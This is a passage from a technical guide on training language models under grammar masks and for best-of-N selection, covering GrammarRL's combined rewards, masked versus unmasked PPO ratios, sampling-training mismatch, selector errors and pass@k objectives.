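$$r = (1-\lambda)\frac{R_{\text{direct}}}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \lambda\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. Each $\sigma$ measures how much its reward typically varies among candidates for the same input, which Tuccio and colleagues estimate from 100 inputs before training. The scaling matters because the two rewards can vary by very different amounts. For the smallest model on scientific abstracts, the direct reward varied about 20 times as much as the reverse reward, which would have had little effect without scaling.

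A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. This applies to the beam-search candidate too, so training makes it less probable if it scores worse than the samples.

One sentence from the gloss task shows why the method needs both rewards. With greedy decoding under the mask, the untrained model gave `THE` a probability of 0.82 and began with it. The mask then permitted only glosses beginning with those letters, and the model had to complete `THEREFORE-DESC`, which was wrong. Beam search avoided this mistake but replaced three important words with `X`, a generic gloss. The direct reward for that output was −1.02, almost the same as the −0.98 for the correct translation. Its reverse reward was far lower than any other candidate's, because an output full of `X`s contains little information about the original sentence. The trained model avoided both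 errors.

### What GrammarRL gained

The table shows results for the smallest and largest of the three Llama models. The scores are BLEU (overlap with a reference translation) for glosses and F1 (which penalizes both missed and incorrect labels) for the other tasks, all out of 100. The trained models used greedy decoding under the mask.

| Task and model | Untrained, greedy | Untrained, beam search | Direct reward only | Reverse reward only | Both rewards |
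|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 55.4 | 57.0 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 30.9 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 54.8 | 57.8 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 59.7 | 78.7 |

With both rewards, the trained model beat the untrained one under greedy decoding on every task and at every size. The gains ranged from 1.0 to 22.8 points and averaged 9.8. Beam search on the untrained model was still better at extracting names, although it needed about three times as much generation.

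Training with a single reward was riskier, leaving the model worse than before training in four of 18 cases. On abstracts, either reward alone lowered the 1B model's score by more than 7 points. On names, the reverse reward alone lowered the 8B model's score by 15.5 points.

The model's errors depended on which reward it was trained on. On the names task, the 1B model trained only on the direct reward left empty 23.7% of the fields that should have contained a name, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid, and the frozen model evidently assigned it a high probability. The model trained only on the reverse reward left just 2.1% of these fields empty, but its overall score was lower than with the direct reward alone, probably because it put wrong names in the fields.

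Combining the rewards limits both errors, but the best balance depends on the task. For the 1B model, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 worked best on names and abstracts, and 0.75 on glosses. Finding the best value needs some labelled examples, though the training needs none. The default of 0.5 never did worse than the untrained model with greedy decoding.

More search during training can also lower scores. Using ten beams instead of three lowered the 1B model's gloss score from 57.0 to 47.0, but using nine samples instead of three changed scores by less than 2 points on every task.

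Tuccio and colleagues also compared the trained 1B model with methods that draw ten outputs from the untrained one and reweight or rank them. On glosses, GrammarRL scored 55.4 and the best of these methods scored 34.6. None of the sampling methods did much better there than greedy decoding, which suggests that the untrained model rarely produced a good translation for them to select. Training can help then because it changes which outputs the model produces. On names, GrammarRL and sequential Monte Carlo were practically equal, at 57.7 and 57.8. On abstracts, reweighting ten samples scored 44.2, ahead of GrammarRL's 40.0. The comparison covers one small model and two test sets per task.

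Tuccio and colleagues left out two comparisons that a developer would want. They didn't train a model on the same rewards without the mask and then switch the mask on, so the results don't show how much the masked rollouts contributed. They also didn't test supervised fine-tuning, although all three datasets contain correct answers.

A training run used 2,000 to 4,000 inputs and took about 5 to 18 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. According to Tuccio and colleagues, changing the grammar requires retraining, so the method suits only grammars that seldom change.

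### Choosing an option

It is useful to first measure how often the unmasked model produces outputs that are both valid and correct. If it does so in even a few percent of attempts, the developer can filter its outputs to get supervised examples, and groups of rollouts will sometimes contain a success to reward. If it almost never does, masked rollouts are a more practical source of valid outputs. But they need a checker that catches nearly every error, because otherwise the model will learn from bad outputs that the mask forces it to produce.

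Developers can also combine the options, for example by using supervised fine-tuning to make valid outputs common enough for reinforcement learning to work. The budgets below come from this section's experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models will need larger budgets.

| Option | Data | Checker | Budget | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small corrective controller | About 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, some of them valid | A masking tool that gives access to its parser | About an hour of sampling | Restores the model's preferences even when they are wrong |
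| Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of valid and correct outputs | Needed only to filter examples | No generation during training, but examples can be expensive | Copies flaws in the examples and leaves some syntax errors |
| Reward from the checker alone | Prompts without answers | Has to judge finished outputs | Around half a day on one GPU | Valid outputs that are empty or wrong |
| Reward for validity and correctness | Prompts with tests or reference answers | Has to judge finished outputs | Around half a day on one GPU, plus the time to run any tests | Too few successes to learn from at the start |
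| Reward for quality under the mask | 2,000 to 4,000 inputs without answers | Has to judge partial outputs quickly and reject few valid ones | 5 to 18 hours on a data-centre GPU | Generic or invented content if the rewards are unbalanced, and a new run for each new grammar |

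## Computing the update when the controller changed the output

Every token in a masked rollout has both an unmasked and a masked probability, and the training program can raise either one to reinforce a good rollout. Tuccio and colleagues use the unmasked probability in GrammarRL, while other projects use the masked one. Both can work, but they teach the model different things, and mixing them in one calculation is a bug.

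### How the two gradients differ

An update moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises some quantity fastest. For each token, that quantity is its log-probability times the rollout's advantage. The masked probability is the unmasked one divided by the permitted mass, so

$$\log \pi_\theta^C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log Z_t$$

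and, with the mask held fixed,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta^C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \nabla_\theta \log Z_t.$$

*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the last term is the average gradient of the permitted tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by their masked probabilities. Subtracting it cancels the gradient on the scores of forbidden tokens.

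Take the support agent again, with a mask that permits only `escalate_case` and `ask_clarify`. The pair picks `ask_clarify`, the case ends well, and the rollout gets an advantage of 1. These are the gradients with respect to the four scores:

| Action | Permitted | Unmasked gradient | Masked gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | no | −0.637 | 0 |
| `escalate_case` | yes | −0.202 | −0.587 |
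| `ask_clarify` | yes | +0.858 | +0.587 |
| `deny_request` | no | −0.019 | 0 |

Suppose training added these numbers directly to the scores. The unmasked update would raise the permitted mass from 0.344 to 0.584, while the masked update would raise it only to 0.359. With the mask on, the probability of `ask_clarify` would rise from 0.413 to 0.670 after the unmasked update and to 0.695 after the masked one. So the unmasked update improves the model's own compliance much more, although the masked update works slightly better for the model and controller together.

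If the case had ended badly, with an advantage of −1, all the signs would flip, so the unmasked update would raise the score of the forbidden `lookup_order` and the permitted mass would fall to 0.20.

### What each choice teaches

Masked probabilities give the exact gradient for the average reward of the model and mask together, provided that the program samples its rollouts from both together. But they never directly teach the model to avoid forbidden tokens. In the two-token example from earlier, the mask permits only `p` after `x`, so the masked probability of `p` is 1 whatever probability the model itself gives it, and its gradient is zero. Masked training can therefore teach the model to start with `x` or with `y`, but not to follow `x` with `p`. The model doesn't need to learn that if it is used with the mask, because the mask supplies the `p`.

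Computing the update with unmasked probabilities does train the model on `p`. When `x p` is the right answer, the update raises the model's own probability of writing it, so the mask has less probability to remove next time. But what the model learns depends on the advantages. Advantages within a group average zero, and every rollout in the group chooses its first token from the same position, so the updates to the forbidden tokens' probabilities roughly cancel there. At later tokens, the total probability of the permitted tokens tends to rise along paths that lead to better answers than average and fall along the others. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing about the format from that group.

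The unmasked update also doesn't optimise the pair's average reward. It doesn't optimise the reward of the model alone either, because the rollouts come from the masked distribution. If invalid outputs earn nothing, a program could correct for this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by the product of its $Z_t$, the permitted mass at each step. If $Z_t$ is 0.9 at each of 200 steps, that product is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the correction would leave almost no learning signal. GrammarRL departs further from an exact gradient by adding a beam-search candidate, which isn't a random sample from either distribution.

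Masked probabilities suit a mask that will always be on, because training then focuses on the choices the mask leaves open. Unmasked probabilities make more sense if the model should also learn the format itself. A third option, in principle, is to use masked probabilities and subtract a small multiple of the distortion, the sum of log(1/$Z_t$), as a separate penalty. The developer can then choose, independently of the reward, how strongly to train the model on the format.

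### One token, four ratios

Many training programs generate a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates from it. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the rollouts. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It also clips the ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that once a token's probability has moved past that range in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the training objective. GRPO uses the same clipped ratio.

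Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.02 at a step where the permitted mass was 0.1. After some updates, the token's probability is 0.03 and the permitted mass is 0.3. The masked probability has fallen from 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 to 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, unmasked | 0.03, unmasked | 1.5 | a choice: tracks the model alone |
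| 0.2, masked | 0.1, masked | 0.5 | a choice: tracks the pair |
| 0.2, masked | 0.03, unmasked | 0.15 | a bug |
| 0.02, unmasked | 0.1, masked | 5 | a bug |

The two legitimate ratios fall on opposite sides of 1 because the other permitted tokens gained proportionally more, going from 0.08 to 0.27 in total. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO stops raising its probability when it uses unmasked ratios, since 1.5 is above the clipping limit, but keeps raising it when it uses masked ratios.

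The bugs do harm from the first update, when the old and new models are identical and the ratio should be 1. Masking only the old side makes the ratio equal to the permitted mass, here 0.1. The token then gets a tenth of its proper weight in a good rollout, and clipping removes it from a bad one. Masking only the new side makes the ratio 10, so clipping removes the token from good rollouts, and the token gets ten times its proper weight in bad ones. Neither bug necessarily crashes the run, so the developer may only notice that the model learns poorly.

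*EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), which trains a network to divide goods fairly, uses the masked version. It stores the mask with every rollout step and reapplies it to both the old and new probabilities in the ratio. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) combines both conventions in a single language-model rollout. The model first picks a conversation strategy from a fixed list of labels, and the program computes old and new probabilities over that list only. The model then writes its message freely, and the program computes the probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The update excludes formatting tokens that the program forces into the text.

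### Evidence from a strategy game

The clearest test of the two choices, which predates most of this work, is in Huang and Ontañón's *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). They proved that the masked gradient is a valid gradient for the masked policy, then trained agents with PPO to harvest resources in a small real-time strategy game. An agent selects a unit by its square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use, so a random pick succeeds 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% on a 24 × 24 map.

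They compared masked updates with what they call naive masking, which samples under the mask but computes the update from unmasked probabilities. A third group had no mask and lost points for invalid actions. The table gives the final score and the share of training completed before the average score reached 40.

| Method | 4 × 4 map | 24 × 24 map |
|---|---|---|
| Mask, masked update | 40.0, after 9% | 40.0, after 18% |
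| Mask, unmasked update | 59.6, after 12% | 38.5, after 49% |
| No mask, penalty of 0.01 | 40.0, after 14% | 0.5, never |

On the small map, the agents with unmasked updates did best and learned to cross the map for extra resources. On the large map, they took more than twice as long to learn as those with masked updates. Their policy also changed far more from one update to the next, probably because unmasked updates had to move nearly all the probability from invalid squares to valid ones.

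The result is more relevant to a language model learning an unfamiliar notation than to one that already writes mostly valid JSON. The JSON model starts with high probability on permitted tokens, while the other may give them very little at many steps. The penalty's failure on the large map also fits the earlier advice to use masked rollouts when the model almost never produces a valid output unaided.

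Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) brought the idea to language models in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. They suspected that vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens made reinforcement learning unstable. Their algorithm, NLPO, generates rollouts under a top-p mask taken from a periodically updated copy of the model. In their pseudocode, the PPO ratio uses unmasked probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator. They found NLPO more stable than plain PPO and better at balancing reward against natural-sounding text. Because NLPO's mask is a training aid, these results aren't evidence about a grammar that stays on after training.

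### Masks that depend on the model

A grammar mask depends only on the text so far, so a program can rebuild it during training by running the same parser over the rollout. A top-p or top-k mask depends on the model's probabilities, which change with every update.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model released in December 2025, describes a fix called Keep Sampling Mask. DeepSeek truncates the vocabulary during rollouts to avoid training on extremely improbable tokens. But if the old model's probabilities cover only the truncated vocabulary and the new model's cover all of it, the ratio compares distributions over different sets of tokens, and training becomes unstable. DeepSeek therefore saves each truncation mask at sampling time and applies it to the new model as well. DeepSeek observed that combining this with top-p sampling helped the model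 keep to one language during training, but gave no figures.

A truncation mask recomputed during the update can differ from the one saved at sampling. With p = 0.9, the support agent can choose among three actions, including `ask_clarify`. If an update raises `lookup_order` and `escalate_case` to a combined 0.9, a recomputed mask drops `ask_clarify`, and every rollout that chose it has a probability of zero at that step under the updated policy. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils*, part of the documentation for a training library, describes functions that apply the same top-k and top-p settings when the trainer computes log-probabilities. The settings then match, but the functions filter the trainer's own scores, so the permitted set can still differ from the one at sampling.

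Saved masks can take up a lot of storage. At one bit per token, a mask over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes about 19 kilobytes, so a rollout of 16,000 tokens would need about 300 megabytes. When truncation leaves only a few permitted tokens, a list of them is much smaller than a mask. For grammars, rerunning the parser is usually easier than saving the masks.

Li and colleagues use masked probabilities on both sides for a different reason. They remove any token less than about 0.0000023 times as probable as the top one, because improbable tokens are especially prone to numerical errors. When they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, the uncorrected run soon collapsed, while runs with this mask stayed stable. Adding a second correction gave a peak score 26.55% above that of the uncorrected run. They also prove that the masked and unmasked distributions at a single step differ in total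 variation distance by exactly 1 − $Z_t$, the probability the mask removes. Their mask removes almost no probability, so it hardly changes the objective. For a grammar that permits a tenth of the probability, the distance is 0.9, and the choice between the two objectives matters far more.

### When sampling and training software disagree

Large projects generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Even with identical weights, the two give slightly different probabilities because they round and order their calculations differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the correction into two factors:

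$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{new model, training program}}{\text{old model, training program}}}_{\text{update ratio}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\text{old model, training program}}{\text{old model, sampling program}}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

PPO clips the update ratio. The mismatch ratio should be close to 1 but occasionally becomes very large, so most methods cap it or drop the tokens where it is extreme. Yu and colleagues use a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident in the token.

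If only the sampling program applies the mask, the mismatch ratio equals the permitted mass, apart from rounding. The correction then treats the controller's effect as numerical error. This problem is worst where the controller intervened most. Li and colleagues discard a whole rollout if any token's weight falls below 0.0001. With a grammar mask applied only in sampling, that rule would discard every rollout containing a step where the permitted mass was below 0.0001, even though the model most needs training on those steps.

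The settings that cause this are easy to miss. vLLM, a widely used sampling program, by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before temperature, penalties or truncation, according to its *v1 guide*. The `processed_logprobs` setting returns them after all of these steps. *vLLM V0 to V1*, an account of moving a training system to the newer version, describes a trainer that expected processed values but received raw ones. Changing the setting removed an obvious offset in the log-probabilities, although a second problem still affected the training curves. In the forum thread *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, another team reported worse rewards after an upgrade and suspected a change in what the processed values included.

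### Implementation checklist

1. **Choose one convention for each part of the output.** Use masked probabilities where the mask will always run and the model needn't learn the rule. Use unmasked ones where it should. Free reasoning before a masked answer needs no mask in either case.
2. **Log enough to reconstruct the step.** Save the chosen token's log-probability at the moment of sampling, the permitted mass, and either the mask or the exact grammar and parser version.
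3. **Check that every saved mask contains the token that the sampler chose.** If one doesn't, the old and new probabilities cover different sets of tokens.
4. **Find out what the sampling program returns.** Run it with a grammar that permits a single token. A masked log-probability is 0, and an unmasked one is normally negative.
5. **Compare old and new probabilities before the first update.** The ratio should be about 1 at every token. If it tracks $Z_t$ or 1/$Z_t$, the program has applied the mask to only one side.
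6. **Treat the mask as a constant when computing gradients.** In low-precision arithmetic, Li and colleagues set forbidden scores to −50 instead of minus infinity, which can produce undefined gradients.
7. **Leave out text that the model didn't write.** *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends marking each token 1 or 0 while building the rollout, with 0 for tool results and retrieved passages. The program should stop if the marks and tokens differ in number, if any mark is neither 0 nor 1, or if all are 0.
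8. **Use the same convention for the model and the reference model in the drift penalty.** A masked penalty doesn't directly limit changes in permitted mass, so log that mass throughout training.
9. **Count the tokens and rollouts that clipping or filtering removes, grouped by permitted mass.** Heavy losses where the mass is low suggest a one-sided mask.
10. **Repeat the checks in items 3 to 5 after every upgrade** of the sampling program, the training library or the parser.

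## Training a model whose answers will be selected from several samples

In best-of-N, the controller picks one of the model's answers after they are all finished. The model has to produce at least one good answer, and the controller, such as a set of unit tests or a learned scorer, has to pick it out. A model trained to give a single good answer may not be the best at producing a set that contains one.

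### Why the best model for one answer can lose with four

Suppose policy A always uses the same method, which solves half of the problems every time and never solves the other half. Policy B varies its method and has a 0.4 probability of solving any given problem on each attempt. With one sample, A solves more problems than B, 50% to 40%. With a perfect selector, B fails on a problem only if all its attempts fail, so it solves 1 − 0.6², or 64%, with two samples and 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, with four. A stays at 50% because it fails on the same problems every time.

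Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of a single answer, so it would prefer A. If one answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$, best-of-N with a perfect selector succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The gradient of this is

$$\nabla_\theta\left[1-(1-p)^N\right] = N(1-p)^{N-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The factor $N(1-p)^{N-1}$ is the weight that training for N samples gives to each problem:

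| Success rate of one answer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 3.9 | 23 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | about 10⁻⁸ |
| 90% | 1 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

A model that solves a problem half the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 32 samples, so training it to solve that problem more often gains almost nothing. With N = 4 samples, a problem gets less weight than in ordinary training once its success rate passes 37%. With N = 32, the threshold is 11%. Problems that the model never solves get the most weight, but the model learns nothing from them because no rollout contains a correct answer to reinforce.

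*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for any single problem, the weight changes the size of the update but not its direction. With pass-or-fail rewards, training for N samples therefore moves effort from problems the model often solves to those it seldom solves, and doesn't reward variety for its own sake.

### Training on the selected answer

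Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, train a model on the answer that best-of-N returns. This is difficult because a tiny change in the model's weights usually doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the selection step provides no gradient.

The probability that best-of-N returns a particular answer does change smoothly. Let $q(x,y)$ be the share of the model's own answers that the selector ranks below $y$. If ties are rare, the model and selector together return $y$ with probability

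$$\pi_\theta^C(y \mid x) = N\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,q(x,y)^{N-1}.$$

With N = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the model's answers appears 2.9 times as often as it would from the model alone, and a median answer appears half as often. Chow and colleagues replace the power of $q$ with an exponential, $e^{\lambda_N q(x,y)}$, where $\lambda_N$ grows with N, and rescale the result. They estimate $q$ by comparing an answer's score with the scores of other samples.

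The imitation version adapts supervised fine-tuning to make best-of-N, rather than the model alone, more likely to return expert answers. Each update makes the expert answers more probable and the answers best-of-N currently returns less probable, until the two kinds of answers look alike.

The reinforcement learning version applies the usual update to the selected answer and also changes the probability of answers that would have outscored it. Those answers become less probable if the selected answer was good, since they would have displaced it, and more probable if it was bad. The reward can come from a different source than the selector's score, so the model can learn to avoid answers that the selector scores too highly.

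The table shows results for Gemma 2B. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which equals the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect selector.

| Measure | Untrained | Best-of-N-aware reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with a learned selector | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| MATH, pass@32 | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| HumanEval, pass@16 | 61.6% | 67.1% |

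Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@16 on HumanEval to 59.8%. On MATH, ordinary supervised fine-tuning left the model performing well below its level before fine-tuning. The imitation version performed best when trained for 32 samples.

The first two rows come from different training runs. The model that reached 30.8% trained with the learned selector, and its pass@32 hardly improved. The model that reached 67.0% trained with the true reward as its selector, and it gained much less when the learned selector chose the answer. A developer should therefore train with the selector that the finished system will use. The gap between the rows also shows how much a weak selector can reduce accuracy. The untrained model's 32 answers included a correct one for 60% of the problems, but the learned selector chose a correct answer for fewer than half of those.

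Training the model for selection from 32 samples also raised the accuracy of a single answer, from 22% to 26%. Training for selection therefore does not have to reduce single-answer accuracy, at least for a model that starts out weak.

### InfAlign

Many tasks, such as summarising a post, have no correct answer to check. Developers then often measure a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, maximise the win rate when both models use best-of-N, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can do this if it uses the right reward $\mathcal{R}$ in place of the scorer's own. The best policy $\pi^*$ and this reward satisfy a pair of equations:

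$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad \mathcal{R}(x,y) = \left.\frac{\partial W}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right|_{\pi=\pi^*}$$

Here $W$ is the win rate under best-of-N, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The first equation makes answers with a high reward more probable. The second defines an answer's reward as how much the win rate would rise if the model wrote that answer slightly more often. This reward depends on the model's other answers, which compete with it for selection, so solving either equation requires the solution to the other. A program could in principle alternate between solving the two, but for a real language model it would have to evaluate every possible answer.

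InfAlign approximates the solution in three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** The original model writes 100 answers to each training prompt. The training program then replaces the raw score of any new answer with $u$, the share of those 100 that it beats.
2. **Transform.** The program applies a function $\Phi$ to $u$ that rises steeply near the top.
3. **Train.** PPO maximises the transformed reward, with the drift penalty.

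Calibration makes the second step manageable. On every prompt, the original model's answers now have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or scorer. Balashankar and colleagues can therefore work out a good function on a toy problem with a single variable and use it for a real model. In the toy problem, the best function has the slope

$$\Phi'(u) = N^2\, G(u)^{N-1}\, u^{N-1},$$

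where $G(u)$ is the share of the trained model's answers that score below $u$. For N = 1, the slope is 1 everywhere. For N = 4, it starts out as $16u^6$, since $G(u) = u$ before training. Making a median answer slightly better then earns a quarter of what it would in training for one sample, while improving an answer near the top earns almost 16 times as much. A simple exponential, $e^{10u}$, did nearly as well in the toy problem as the exact solution.

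Balashankar and colleagues tested this on PaLM-2 S, one of Google's smaller models at the time. Under best-of-4, the win rate was up to 3% higher on helpful dialogue and up to 8% higher on summaries of Reddit posts than with the best competing method. The milder function $e^{5u}$ worked better for best-of-2, but both functions beat the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32, so the choice of N didn't matter much. The judge was a larger PaLM-2 model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Gains of a few percent with such a judge suggest an improvement, but people might not notice it.

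### Distilling best-of-N into the model

Best-of-N distillation trains a model to produce in one attempt the kind of answer that best-of-N would have selected. Two methods for this appeared in 2024. BOND brings the model's distribution closer to that of the selected answers, and BoNBoN trains the model on the best and worst answers in each batch. The deployed system then doesn't need the extra samples or the selector.

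If distillation from best-of-4 worked perfectly, policy B would solve 87% of problems with a single answer. But it would first have to learn which method suits which problem. The selector can find this out by running unit tests, whereas the model has to predict it before answering. Distillation therefore works best when the model can learn to predict which answers the selector would choose. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction between the two aims. It also describes an iterative form of BOND, in which each round distils best-of-N from the previous round's model. Two perfect rounds with N = 4 would match best-of-16 from the original model.

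A developer can still draw several samples from a distilled model, but distillation doesn't train it for that use. In InfAlign's terms, distillation uses the logarithm of $u$ as its reward. This reward is close to optimal when the model gives one answer, but in the toy problem it did worse than the exponential under best-of-4. Distillation makes sense when users can't wait for several samples or the selector is too expensive to run. If the system will have a reliable selector, training the model for that selector is better.

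### When the selector makes mistakes

A larger N also produces more wrong answers that a selector overrates, and how much harm they do depends on how it chooses. Take a selector that accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, then returns one of the accepted answers at random. Any one answer passes with probability $s = ap + b(1-p)$. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the selector returns a correct answer with probability

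$$\frac{ap}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As N grows, this rises toward $ap/s$, the share of accepted answers that are correct. A selector that returns the top-scoring answer can get worse as N grows. Suppose that 1% of policy B's answers are wrong but score higher than any correct one, and that correct answers outscore all the rest. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains a correct answer and none of the misleading ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.59^N$. The table compares three selectors for policy B.

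| Samples | Perfect selector | Accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers | Top score, with 1% misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 4 | 87% | 76% | 84% |
| 8 | 98% | 85% | 91% |
| 16 | 100% | 86% | 85% |
| 64 | 100% | 86% | 53% |

With the top-score selector, accuracy peaks at eight samples, and with 100 samples it is lower than with one. Real scorers show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics rose and then fell as N increased. Chow and colleagues saw accuracy fall with larger N at high temperatures, where the model more often produces odd answers that the selector misjudges.

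The selector returns wrong answers most often on hard problems. If policy B solved a problem only 5% of the time, the selector in the third column would return a correct answer in 15% of cases with four samples and a wrong one in 31%. With 64 samples, these figures would rise to 32% and 68%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be a false positive.

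This matters for training because the weight $N(1-p)^{N-1}$ is largest on hard problems. If the selector in this example also provided the reward, about two thirds of the rewarded answers on such a problem would be wrong, and the weight would increase their influence on training. If a stricter check than the selector exists, the reward should come from that check. For example, training can use a full test suite even when the deployed system can run only a few tests.

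Better models can also be harder to check. Iyengar found that the standard HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o, so it is worth measuring the selector's errors again after training the model. Learned scorers showed a similar effect, but it disappeared when Iyengar reset the passing score for each model.

Using more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On one set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges, and taking a majority of nine judgements instead of one barely changed accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the same change raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples. A selector can also make results worse when there are few samples. When a coding agent made only one attempt at each software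 issue, rejecting patches that a language model judged unlikely to work lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected patches were correct.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explains that when there are many samples, a selector can miss some correct answers and still work well, but not if it accepts many wrong ones. Developers can also train the selector. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach 1.7-billion-parameter models to pick the correct candidate from a set. These models beat majority voting in mathematics and code, and could also select among answers from models stronger than the ones whose answers they had trained on.

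### Loss of diversity after reinforcement learning

The first experiments used Gemma and PaLM-2 models, which are now old. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise newer models' success rate when they get one attempt but lower it when they get many.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming contest problems with GRPO. Pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. *What Broke & Why* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. With 64 samples and a perfect selector, the untrained Qwen3-14B would solve more problems than the trained one.

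The model's answers also become more alike. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that GRPO lowered three measures of diversity in Qwen2.5 models on all six mathematics benchmarks tested. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), settling on particular answers to questions the model can solve also leads it to try fewer different answers to those it can't. After enough training, the model had solved fewer of the training questions than the original model had with the same number of samples.

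*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that GRPO may contribute to the fall in pass@k by giving a large weight to problems that the model has almost mastered. The paper shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives a problem with success rate $p$ the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 at a success rate of 1%, 2 at 50%, and about 10 again at 99%.

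Changing the drift penalty can also protect diversity. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's own answers, so a solution that the model has stopped producing barely affects it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes other penalties, including one that averages over the original model's answers. With that penalty, the model has to keep assigning probability to the solutions it started with.

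### Training for pass@k

The more direct remedy is to make pass@k the training objective. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this by changing the rewards within each group of rollouts. Given $n$ rollouts and a target of $k$ samples, a correct answer gets a reward of $k/n$. A wrong answer gets $k/n$ times the chance that $k-1$ answers drawn from the other rollouts include a correct one.

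With four rollouts and $k = 2$, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.5. A wrong answer receives 0.17 if one of the four is correct, 0.33 if two are, and 0.5 if three are. In the last case, the rewards provide no reason to prefer a correct answer, because any pair drawn from the group already includes one.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B on one set of programming problems and tested it on HumanEval, with 16 rollouts per problem:

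| Trained for | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 37.7% | 48.2% | 55.1% | 61.0% |
| k = 2 | 36.8% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 65.9% |
| k = 4 | 36.5% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 69.5% |
| k = 8 | 35.8% | 55.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |

Training for eight samples lowered the score by 1.9 points with one sample and raised it by 10.9 points with sixteen. With four samples, training with k = 4 worked better than training with k = 8, so it helps to know in advance how many samples will be drawn. Walder and Karkhanis also tried training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1. This kept pass@1 as high as ordinary training did and still improved pass@k.

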